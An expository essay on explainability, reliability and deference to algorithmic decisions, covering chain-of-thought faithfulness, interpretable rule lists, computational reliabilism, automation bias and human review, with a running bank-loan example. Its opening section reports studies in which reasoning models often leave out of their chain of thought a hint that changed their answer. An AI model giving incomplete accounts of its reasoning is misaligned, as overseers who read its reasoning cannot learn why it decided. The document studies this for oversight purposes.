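In a common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would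 usually not have learned why the answer changed.

Later results are higher, but they depend heavily on how researchers score them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model judged 69.7% of the chains of thought to be faithful, while a second scoring method gave 82.6% for the same texts. The models and hints also differed from those of 2025, so the increase may not be an improvement. In the same study, the gap between the chain of thought and the final answer was even larger. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers, which are normally all that a bank's customer would see.

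*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still be faithful. Any short account of a large computation has to omit something, and the steps the model does write may still affect the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it. But if the omitted fact is the one that changed the decision, the account does not give people the reason they asked for, even if every sentence in it is true.

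Developers still read chains of thought to look for misbehaviour, though in 2026 they generally described the chains as useful but incomplete evidence of what a model is doing. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, revealed intermediate steps that the model had not written down.

If a bank's language model gives an applicant's letter a low score and generates the explanation "vague plans for repayment", an auditor can treat that explanation as a hypothesis. She can rewrite the plans in more detail and see whether the score rises.

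### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should not need to reconstruct a model's reasoning after the decision. If an explanation matches a model's outputs 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know which group she is in. If it matched every time, the institution could use the explanation as its model and discard the original. This is a strong argument against approximations such as LIME, but a weaker one against counterfactuals, which can be exactly right about one applicant without being able to replace the model.

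Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from the Florida data that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. This is the entire model:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
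3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total, which is the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. It can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

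Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Its faults are easy to see. It flags a man with no record the day before his 21st birthday and clears him the day after. Its first rule treats men and women differently, and it predicts arrest rather than crime. A defendant could raise any of these points in court.

### How much accuracy readability costs

For tabular data in which each column already has a meaning, such as income or number of convictions, Rudin disputes the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain complex models of home loans. Rudin and Radin wrote in 2019 that deep networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1% on the competition's data, and that an interpretable model matched the best of them. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise suspect that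 the networks they trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple rules.

The earlier findings about equally good models help to explain this, because if thousands of models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. But most of the successful examples come from researchers who specialise in interpretable models, and a bank can't know how much accuracy it would lose with a simple model until it has tried both kinds on its own data.

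Single pixels mean nothing to a person, so a short list of rules for classifying images by their pixels would be neither readable nor accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A user can see, for example, that the network matched a bird's head with the head of a known species. The network was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. It is also only partly readable, because an ordinary network still determines which parts count as similar.

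*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building interpretability into language models from the start. It argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that a model's predictions depend on variables people can read. Explanations added later may be right, but nobody can guarantee it. Building interpretability in could make it easier to see which concepts or training texts affected an output. A person still could not work through the model like the four rules above, and no model as simple as those rules writes nearly as well as a large language model.

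### Objections to readable models

Readable models often take more work to build, because finding the best short list of rules can be a hard computing problem and someone has to design inputs that make sense. A company may also be unable to charge much for a model that fits on a postcard, which gives it a reason to prefer secrecy. Rudin recognises both obstacles. They explain why companies sell opaque models, but a court or hospital could still refuse to buy them.

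A more serious objection is that being able to read a rule does not justify using it. The 78 Catalan models were all readable, yet they gave different results for many inmates, and Amsterdam did not foresee which groups its readable welfare model would wrongly flag. Reading a rule also doesn't reveal causes. A reader can't tell from the list above why young men are arrested more often, or whether a training programme would help.

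Readability also depends on the reader. Almost anyone can understand four rules, but a list of 200 may be clear only to someone who can spend a day studying it. Even a short formula can include an opaque score from another company as an input.

### Do people catch more errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the expectation that people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) describes their series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its output, although the predictions were identical.

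Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow that output more closely than the other participants did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who saw the formula were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's strange features.

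Adding explanations to an opaque system doesn't reliably help either. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to decide where to send patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants chose a place on a map, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. The assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both.

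None of the explanations made people better at accepting the assistant's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. Members of the public found visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but did not make better decisions with them. On average, they chose the right place in three of the eight rounds, and the officers did so in four. Always following the assistant would have given the right place in four rounds, and always following the written police notes would have given it in five. Twelve members of the public said they accepted the assistant's choice when an explanation was hard to follow.

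This experiment is a limited test of explanations in general. The assistant was fictional, and the researchers had decided beforehand which places counted as correct, so its explanations may have contained few clues about when it was wrong. The study also included only 12 officers, divided among four conditions, which is too few to learn much about experts.

In both experiments, people judged one case after another, usually within minutes. Experts can also study a whole model before anyone uses it, and readability has clearly helped there. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a readable model of pneumonia deaths had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors knew this was wrong and dangerous. In the training data, patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The doctors could find the error by reading the model, and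 the developers could remove that one effect without retraining the rest.

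## Whether a good track record can replace understanding

Doctors found the pneumonia model's error about asthma by reading the model, and checking it against hospital records would not have exposed the error. Yet people constantly rely on things whose workings they cannot inspect, including their own eyes. Some philosophers argue that we can also be justified in believing an algorithm that nobody understands, if there is enough evidence that it works.

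### Computational reliabilism

*Process reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this view to computer simulations. They treat the steps of a computation like the steps of an argument. If scientists had to check every step, they would not be justified in believing most simulations. Durán and Formanek think this requirement is too strong and that scientists can instead use evidence from outside the computation.

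They name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The bank could check that its software calculates scores correctly and that the scores match how often borrowers repay. It could also test whether the scores stay much the same when it changes doubtful assumptions, find out how well similar models have worked elsewhere, and ask experienced lenders whether the inputs make sense.

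Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory, now called *computational reliabilism*, to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a *propensity*, a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so it requires more than a good track record. If the bank's model was right about 900 of its last 1,000 borrowers, that is evidence of such a propensity, but luck or an economic boom could also explain the result.

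Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and careful handling of data. The second is a connection between the algorithm and established knowledge of its subject, and the third is scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and replication. Durán considers technical performance necessary but not sufficient, and leaves open how to weigh the three kinds when they conflict.

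In this definition, "most of the time" could mean 51%, which would be far too low for a decision about prison, so someone still has to decide how many errors are acceptable. It is also unclear which process has to be reliable, a difficulty philosophers call the *generality problem*. The bank's model may be reliable for applicants in general but unreliable for people who have recently changed posts within one firm. The loan applicant belongs to both groups, so whether the bank is justified in believing her score depends on which group we consider.

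### An accurate classifier that nobody should believe

Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that, given a random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's face as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photos. It also stayed accurate when they changed its design.

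Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for judging from someone's face that he was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connected facial features with any established knowledge of crime. According to Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding is limited by *link uncertainty* rather than by complexity or opacity alone. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. Even if Wu and Zhang could have read every step of their network, they would still have needed evidence that faces reveal criminality.

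High accuracy on one set of photos does not establish that the network is right most of the time, which a strict reliabilist might consider enough to justify its outputs whether or not they fit with other knowledge. The network may have learned a shortcut, such as a difference in how the two groups of photos were taken, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule out several of these. Its flags would also be less reliable in a population with few criminals. Suppose it is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals, and 100 of 10,000 people are criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 non-criminals, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. Knowledge of the subject helps us judge whether accuracy in a test is likely to carry over to other cases.

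### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should likewise be willing to use accurate algorithms that nobody can explain. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Relying on a plausible account of how a drug works can mislead doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of death. A randomised trial then found that some of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

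But a clinical trial measures what difference a drug makes, by comparing patients who receive it with similar patients who do not. The pneumonia model predicted deaths accurately under the care that patients were already getting. If a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made the predictions accurate. The comparison with medicine therefore supports using an opaque model when a trial has shown that people do better with it, which is a harder test than matching past records. Even then, the evidence may not apply to a later version of the model. A bank may retrain its model every few months, whereas a drug keeps the same composition after its trial.

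How much anyone needs to understand also depends on the purpose. Ratti calls scientists' ability to hold their tools to their own standards *epistemic control*, which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the tool's operation match the field's standards. *Tracing* requires that at least one scientist can follow how the tool produced its result. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and meeting them makes errors easier to find but does not guarantee success.

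Ratti applies the tracking condition to cancer research. Biologists explain a cancer by showing how particular genes, molecules and processes interact, and they cannot find such an explanation in a very large model. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's categories with clinical and laboratory measurements. The model therefore fails the tracking condition for explanation but can meet it for classification. Ratti warns that using opaque models can lead scientists to aim for prediction and classification, even in fields that value explanation more.

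### Black holes and a method with outside checks

Doboszewski and Elder examine how scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without knowing how it works. One of their examples is a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a neural network on 1,488 trails that 11,482 volunteers had found. The network then searched the whole archive and found 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The unconfirmed finds did little harm because experts could check each one without knowing how the network had chosen the pictures.

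The Event Horizon Telescope images black holes by combining radio telescopes around the world to act like one telescope the size of the Earth. It samples the incoming radio waves at only a few points, so very different images fit the same data, and software has to add assumptions to choose among them. To find out which features were real, the scientists compared images made with several methods and settings. A ring appeared consistently, but the positions of bright spots on it depended on the method, so the scientists did not trust them.

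These official images did not involve machine learning. Analysis takes so long, however, that the image of the black hole M87\* published in 2025 used data from 2021, and faster methods are attractive. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such methods:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
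3. They test the method on a subject that they have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of familiar objects. In new territory, where the third is unavailable, scientists need the fourth.

A case from cosmology shows why the first condition matters. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy, and its estimates were accurate to within about 10%. But a network trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. Tests on only the simulations it was trained on would have made it look reliable.

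PRIMO, a machine learning method used to produce an image of M87\* about twice as sharp as the original, also has difficulty meeting the conditions. It learned patterns from more than 30,000 simulated pictures of hot gas around black holes, and uses them to fill in what the telescope missed. The finest details therefore come from the simulations, and no independent observation can yet confirm them. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the original analysis of the same data, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems. Its developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's resolution. In one test, a version of PRIMO trained on random blobs could still reconstruct black hole images, which suggests that the simulations do not dictate the overall picture.

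PRIMO's algorithm is less opaque than a neural network, so its main weakness is its dependence on the simulations. For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation satisfied all 11 constraints that scientists had drawn from observations. They could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the numerical calculation was at fault. Scientists need to understand the simulations to know what to correct, whereas experts in the asteroid search could correct the network's mistakes one at a time without understanding the network.

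The framework is still a proposal for future imaging, so it has no track record of its own. It also allows machine learning mainly where other methods can check the results, so it supports only fairly modest reliance on opaque methods. A bank would find the fourth condition especially hard to meet, because separately built loan models often make the same errors.

### When the record runs out

One objection to relying on a track record is that it covers only cases like those already tested. Durán accepts this and says an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán thinks it succeeded in the United States, although he cites reports that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. The American results gave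 Korean and Danish hospitals little reason to prefer Watson's advice to their own doctors', though the disagreement does not prove that Watson was wrong.

A reliabilist can reply by limiting each claim of reliability to a stated range of cases and continuing to test. This works if someone can tell when a case falls outside the range. A model used at a hospital in a new country obviously needs new tests, but a loan application from someone with an unusual career looks like any other. Some understanding of what the model relies on would help the bank notice such cases before errors accumulate.

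Some judgements also have no later outcome to check. If the bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether she would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. With 200 such loans, it could estimate the share who repay to within about six percentage points, at the cost of some bad debts. A court could hardly release prisoners at random for the same purpose. And if a model grades essays or decides whether a comment is hateful, no later event will show whether it was right.

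Durán's broader kinds of evidence provide a partial reply, because experts can examine the method and compare its judgements with their own. But this comparison checks whether the model agrees with the experts, so a model that has learned a prejudice they share will look reliable. Experts may also disagree about what the model should detect when the judgement is contested, such as whether a comment is hateful.

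The loan applicant has a different complaint, which is that even an excellent record shows only how people with her score tend to behave, not what counted against her. A reliabilist can answer that the bank may be justified in believing the score and still owe her a reason. Doboszewski and Elder similarly see little need for explanations in black hole imaging, but say that defendants may have a right to know why they received a decision, and in particular to be assured that it was not based on race.

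Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, suggests that when nobody can understand how a system works, people should at least be able to contest its outputs. Some American defendants could not do even this, because courts did not let them cross-examine COMPAS as they could a human witness. A right to contest would help the loan applicant if the bank had to consider her ten years with the same employer. But it would be of little use unless the bank explained enough of the decision for her to know that the "years" field had lowered her score.

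### Who answers for the result

Even a very reliable algorithm cannot take responsibility for a mistake. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this creates a problem for science. Researchers in large collaborations cannot check all of each other's work, so they have to trust their colleagues. On a widely accepted view, this trust is more than the way we rely on a clock, because we can only trust someone who can be held accountable. If a result depends on a network that nobody can understand, it is unclear who can be held accountable for that result.

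*Of opaque oracles* replies that AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample from scientific practice. Researchers can compare some of its predicted protein shapes with laboratory measurements, and its developers can answer for how they trained and tested it, though not for every step behind a prediction. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may be too demanding, and notes that some uncertainty is inevitable in purely human research too. Peters argues that developers can be responsible for how an opaque system processes information and that methods for explaining AI can supply public reasons for its outputs, but Koskinen rejects both claims.

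The claim about developers seems stronger than the one about explanations, because many post-hoc explanations do not reliably show what produced an output. A developer can be at fault for skipping a test or ignoring complaints without understanding every parameter. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue similarly in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the systems do. But they warn that a person assigned to supervise a system may not be able to intervene in time. Making that person responsible would give the public someone to blame but would not make the system safer.

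### The charge of a double standard

Human judgement is opaque too. A loan officer may not know why an applicant made a bad impression, and nobody can inspect the officer's brain to find out. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) therefore worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly attribute the greater concern about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

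Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because courts and banks may need to demand more transparency from both people and AI systems. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

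A common reply to the first premise is that people can be questioned. This helps less than it seems if the officer's explanation is a story made up afterwards. But questioning also lets the applicant mention her ten years with the same employer, and the officer can reconsider on the spot. If the officer gives a reason, a manager can check whether it counted against other applicants, and can discipline an officer who treats people unfairly. A fixed model cannot consider a fact it has no input for, and it repeats the same mistake with everyone it scores.

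In other respects, people are harder to examine than models. An auditor can submit the same application to a model a thousand times and change only the name, but an officer would soon notice the repetition. So a stricter standard for models is hard to defend if it simply assumes that people understand their own decisions. It is easier to defend when an institution gives people a way to challenge an officer's decision but no comparable way to challenge a model's.

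### Which kinds of objectivity reliability can secure

A good track record can show that an algorithm's judgements are accurate, but only for the kinds of cases tested, and only if some outcome or independent measurement shows whether they were right. An algorithm can follow a fixed procedure without being reliable, because a bad model applies its rule as consistently as a good one. Even a reliable algorithm's judgements depend on people's values, because someone has to choose the target and decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

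Agreement among independent judges can be evidence of reliability, as it was for the ring around the black hole. A single model's good record cannot provide that agreement. Openness to criticism depends on the institution using the model as well as on the model itself. Two banks could use the same model with the same excellent record, and only one might reconsider its decision when an applicant objects.

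## How far people defer to an algorithm's judgement

Whether a bank reconsiders a score when an applicant objects depends partly on how its staff regard the score. People can treat a judgement as objective without checking whether it is objective in any of the five senses of the word, or ignore one that is.

For *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed 25 leaders, data scientists and investors at companies whose phone apps lend money in countries such as India and Kenya. The apps collect data from an applicant's phone, and a learned model turns the data into a credit score. Interviewees described machine learning as objective, and a co-founder of one company said, "data is the truth". An interviewee at another company spoke of choosing the inputs by "leav[ing] it to the machine". He said that customers who take a lot of selfies tend to repay worse, and that his company doesn't really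 try to explain such patterns.

Many interviewees also thought their models were fair because the models did not use gender. Yet they reported that women repaid better than men but got fewer and smaller loans. At two companies in India, only 20% to 30% of borrowers were women. Part of this gap arises before scoring, since fewer women apply or own a smartphone. The companies did not give Smith the data needed to separate the causes. Several interviewees acknowledged that a model can infer gender from other inputs, such as income.

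These companies replaced the loan officer's discretion with a fixed procedure, and the interviewees inferred from this that the scores were also true and unprejudiced. Smith invited more than 160 people and interviewed 25, so we don't know how common this attitude is among developers. Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice have had more mixed results.

### Confidence after a visible error

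*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. A second group saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

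The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in tasks about students, and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, their average confidence in the model was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

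Someone who saw only the model's results could reasonably lose some confidence in it, because it may have been less accurate than they expected. This doesn't explain the choices of people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts. Of these, 83% had watched the model beat the human forecaster, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

### Advice labelled as an algorithm's

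Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had seen no errors. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured

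$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}$$

Someone who first guesses 183 pounds, is advised 163 and then says 174 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. People gave the advice this weight on average when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Neither group relied on the advice too much, because it was the average guess of 415 people and deserved more weight than one person's guess.

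In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. So some of the apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself. These findings are compatible with the 2015 studies, because participants in those studies who had seen no results also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

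Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 experts who worked in American national security. Unlike the public, the experts put little weight on advice, whether it came from people or from an algorithm. As a result, they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

### Following advice that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. It can lead people to follow bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it can also lead them to miss a problem because the system did not point it out.

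*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the product and chose how often its suggestions would be wrong, so we can't infer from these figures how many mistakes happen in hospitals.

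Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice forecast. Radiologists usually have to wait for a biopsy or a later scan, so they may never find out that a suggestion was wrong. This difference may explain why Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good model and the radiologists followed bad advice, though neither study tested that explanation.

Recent experiments with AI advice address the same question as the 2015 and 2019 studies, but with different designs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave wrong answers more often and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy only partly reversed this.

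In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. Most of these overrides were mistakes, since people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If every override of incorrect advice led to the right answer, people were right in at most about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following the advice. Different displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

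People can also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred donation advice from a language model to advice from a person, but they donated no more or less than people who had received advice from a person or no advice at all.

### Less outrage at discrimination

If people think a machine has no prejudice, they may also object less when it discriminates. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. More than 3,900 people took part, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. They were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. Bigman and colleagues also report that participants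 were less likely to find the company legally liable for an algorithm's discrimination, and gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

People may be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, and the proposed explanation is that they think machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. The reason for the weaker outrage is therefore unsettled.

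### An experiment in college admissions

Most of these experiments used invented advice or decisions with no consequences for anyone else. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions about 19,545 applicants to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring test scores and wanted help directing its officers' attention. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on decisions from the previous year and the other on decisions from the previous two years. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, the models ranked the admitted one higher about 87% and 88% of the time.

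Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, where 10 meant the top tenth of predicted chances. The two models scored 73.2% of applicants differently, by about two points on average. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to show for each applicant, and officers did not know which model it came from. The random choice allowed a fair test of whether a higher score helps, without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

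The table covers the applicants on whom the models disagreed. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
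| Both cases together | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 (−0.2 to +1.1) |

The overall difference is small and could easily be due to chance. But few applicants got in, so a difference of one percentage point would raise an applicant's probability of getting in from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter. The data rule out a large effect of the score, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to applicants.

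If officers followed the score, a bigger gap between the two scores should have had a bigger effect, but Lee and colleagues find no such pattern. In their table of results by gap, the estimates for cases where Model 1 gave the higher score have the wrong sign, given the admission rates beside them. With the signs corrected, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 2.4 percentage points where the scores differed by three, but lowered it by 4.3 percentage points where they differed by five. An effect that reverses like this is probably mostly chance, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

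Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them while discounting small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every officer saw a score for every applicant. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have risen even if nobody had looked at it, because the models predicted whom the university would admit.

### Courts and child welfare

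Lee and colleagues also review studies of risk scores in public institutions, where officials respond in very different ways. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for pretrial release decisions, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

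People's freedom to depart from an algorithm's recommendation reduced racial disparity in one place and increased it in another. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use an algorithm to help decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found a 9% gap between the shares of Black and white children that staff selected, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, a reform based recommended bail decisions on a risk score. Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

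### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The radiologists received a wrong answer to the question they had to decide. The admissions officers received one of two defensible predictions of what their institution would do, along with essays and recommendation letters that the models had used only in part or not at all. Officers could therefore resist arbitrary differences in scores and still be misled by a clearly wrong score.

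Expertise is a popular explanation for why some people defer less to algorithms, but the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine with it used online workers who had no stake in the task. But the mammogram study found automation bias among experts doing a familiar task. The effect of expertise is also hard to isolate, because researchers can't assign it at random and experts usually have more time, better information and more reason to care.

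Paying people for accuracy reduced their reliance on bad AI advice, as described above. Effort also affects how often people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. This suggests that a bank will get fewer corrections if its software requires a written justification for overruling a score but not for accepting one. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

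Other explanations remain untested in these field settings. The university used the score as a rough signal for directing attention, with no threshold or recommended decision, whereas Kentucky's score produced a default that applied unless judges departed from it. Lee and colleagues think that features like these may explain their result, but they varied neither these features nor time pressure. The officers did have more applications than before, and they still did not follow the scores mechanically. An experiment could show some officers a number and others a recommendation to admit or reject.

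### What a human in the loop guarantees

Institutions often answer worries about algorithms by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who has the final say. Having the authority to reject the output, however, doesn't guarantee that this person will notice errors or treat people equally. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that Lee and colleagues cite, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

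A reviewer may also make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Brayne and Christin, who observed a police department and a criminal court, found that algorithms tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. For example, bank clerks who learn which answers produce an approval may exercise their discretion when they fill in the form, and no reviewer will see it.

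Suppose the bank asks an officer to review every refusal. An officer who sees only the score of 0.71 and the entry "1 year" has no reason to doubt the refusal, because the form does not show the loan applicant's ten years with the same employer.

The bank could partly check whether such reviews work. Its threshold of 0.75 means it roughly breaks even on a group in which 75% repay. If officers approve 200 people whom the model would have refused, and 170 of them repay, the officers have recognised something that the model's scores did not reflect. If only 130 repay, the officers' decisions have cost the bank money. The bank cannot use this method to check the refusals that officers uphold.

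## What transparency requires in practice

An officer who reviews the decision to refuse the loan applicant sees only what the bank's software displays, and the applicant usually sees even less. Giving them all the model's parameters would hardly help, since neither could work through a large network. De Laat points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) that any call for transparency has to specify what an institution should disclose and to whom. The applicant, the officer, an auditor, a court and the general public need different information because they can each do different things with it.

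### The person judged

To challenge the bank's refusal, the applicant needs to be able to find a mistake and take it to someone who can correct it. The table shows what the bank could tell her. Some details in the table are invented.

| Item | What the bank tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts whether a borrower will pay every instalment within 30 days of the due date. | Object if the bank uses the score for anything else |
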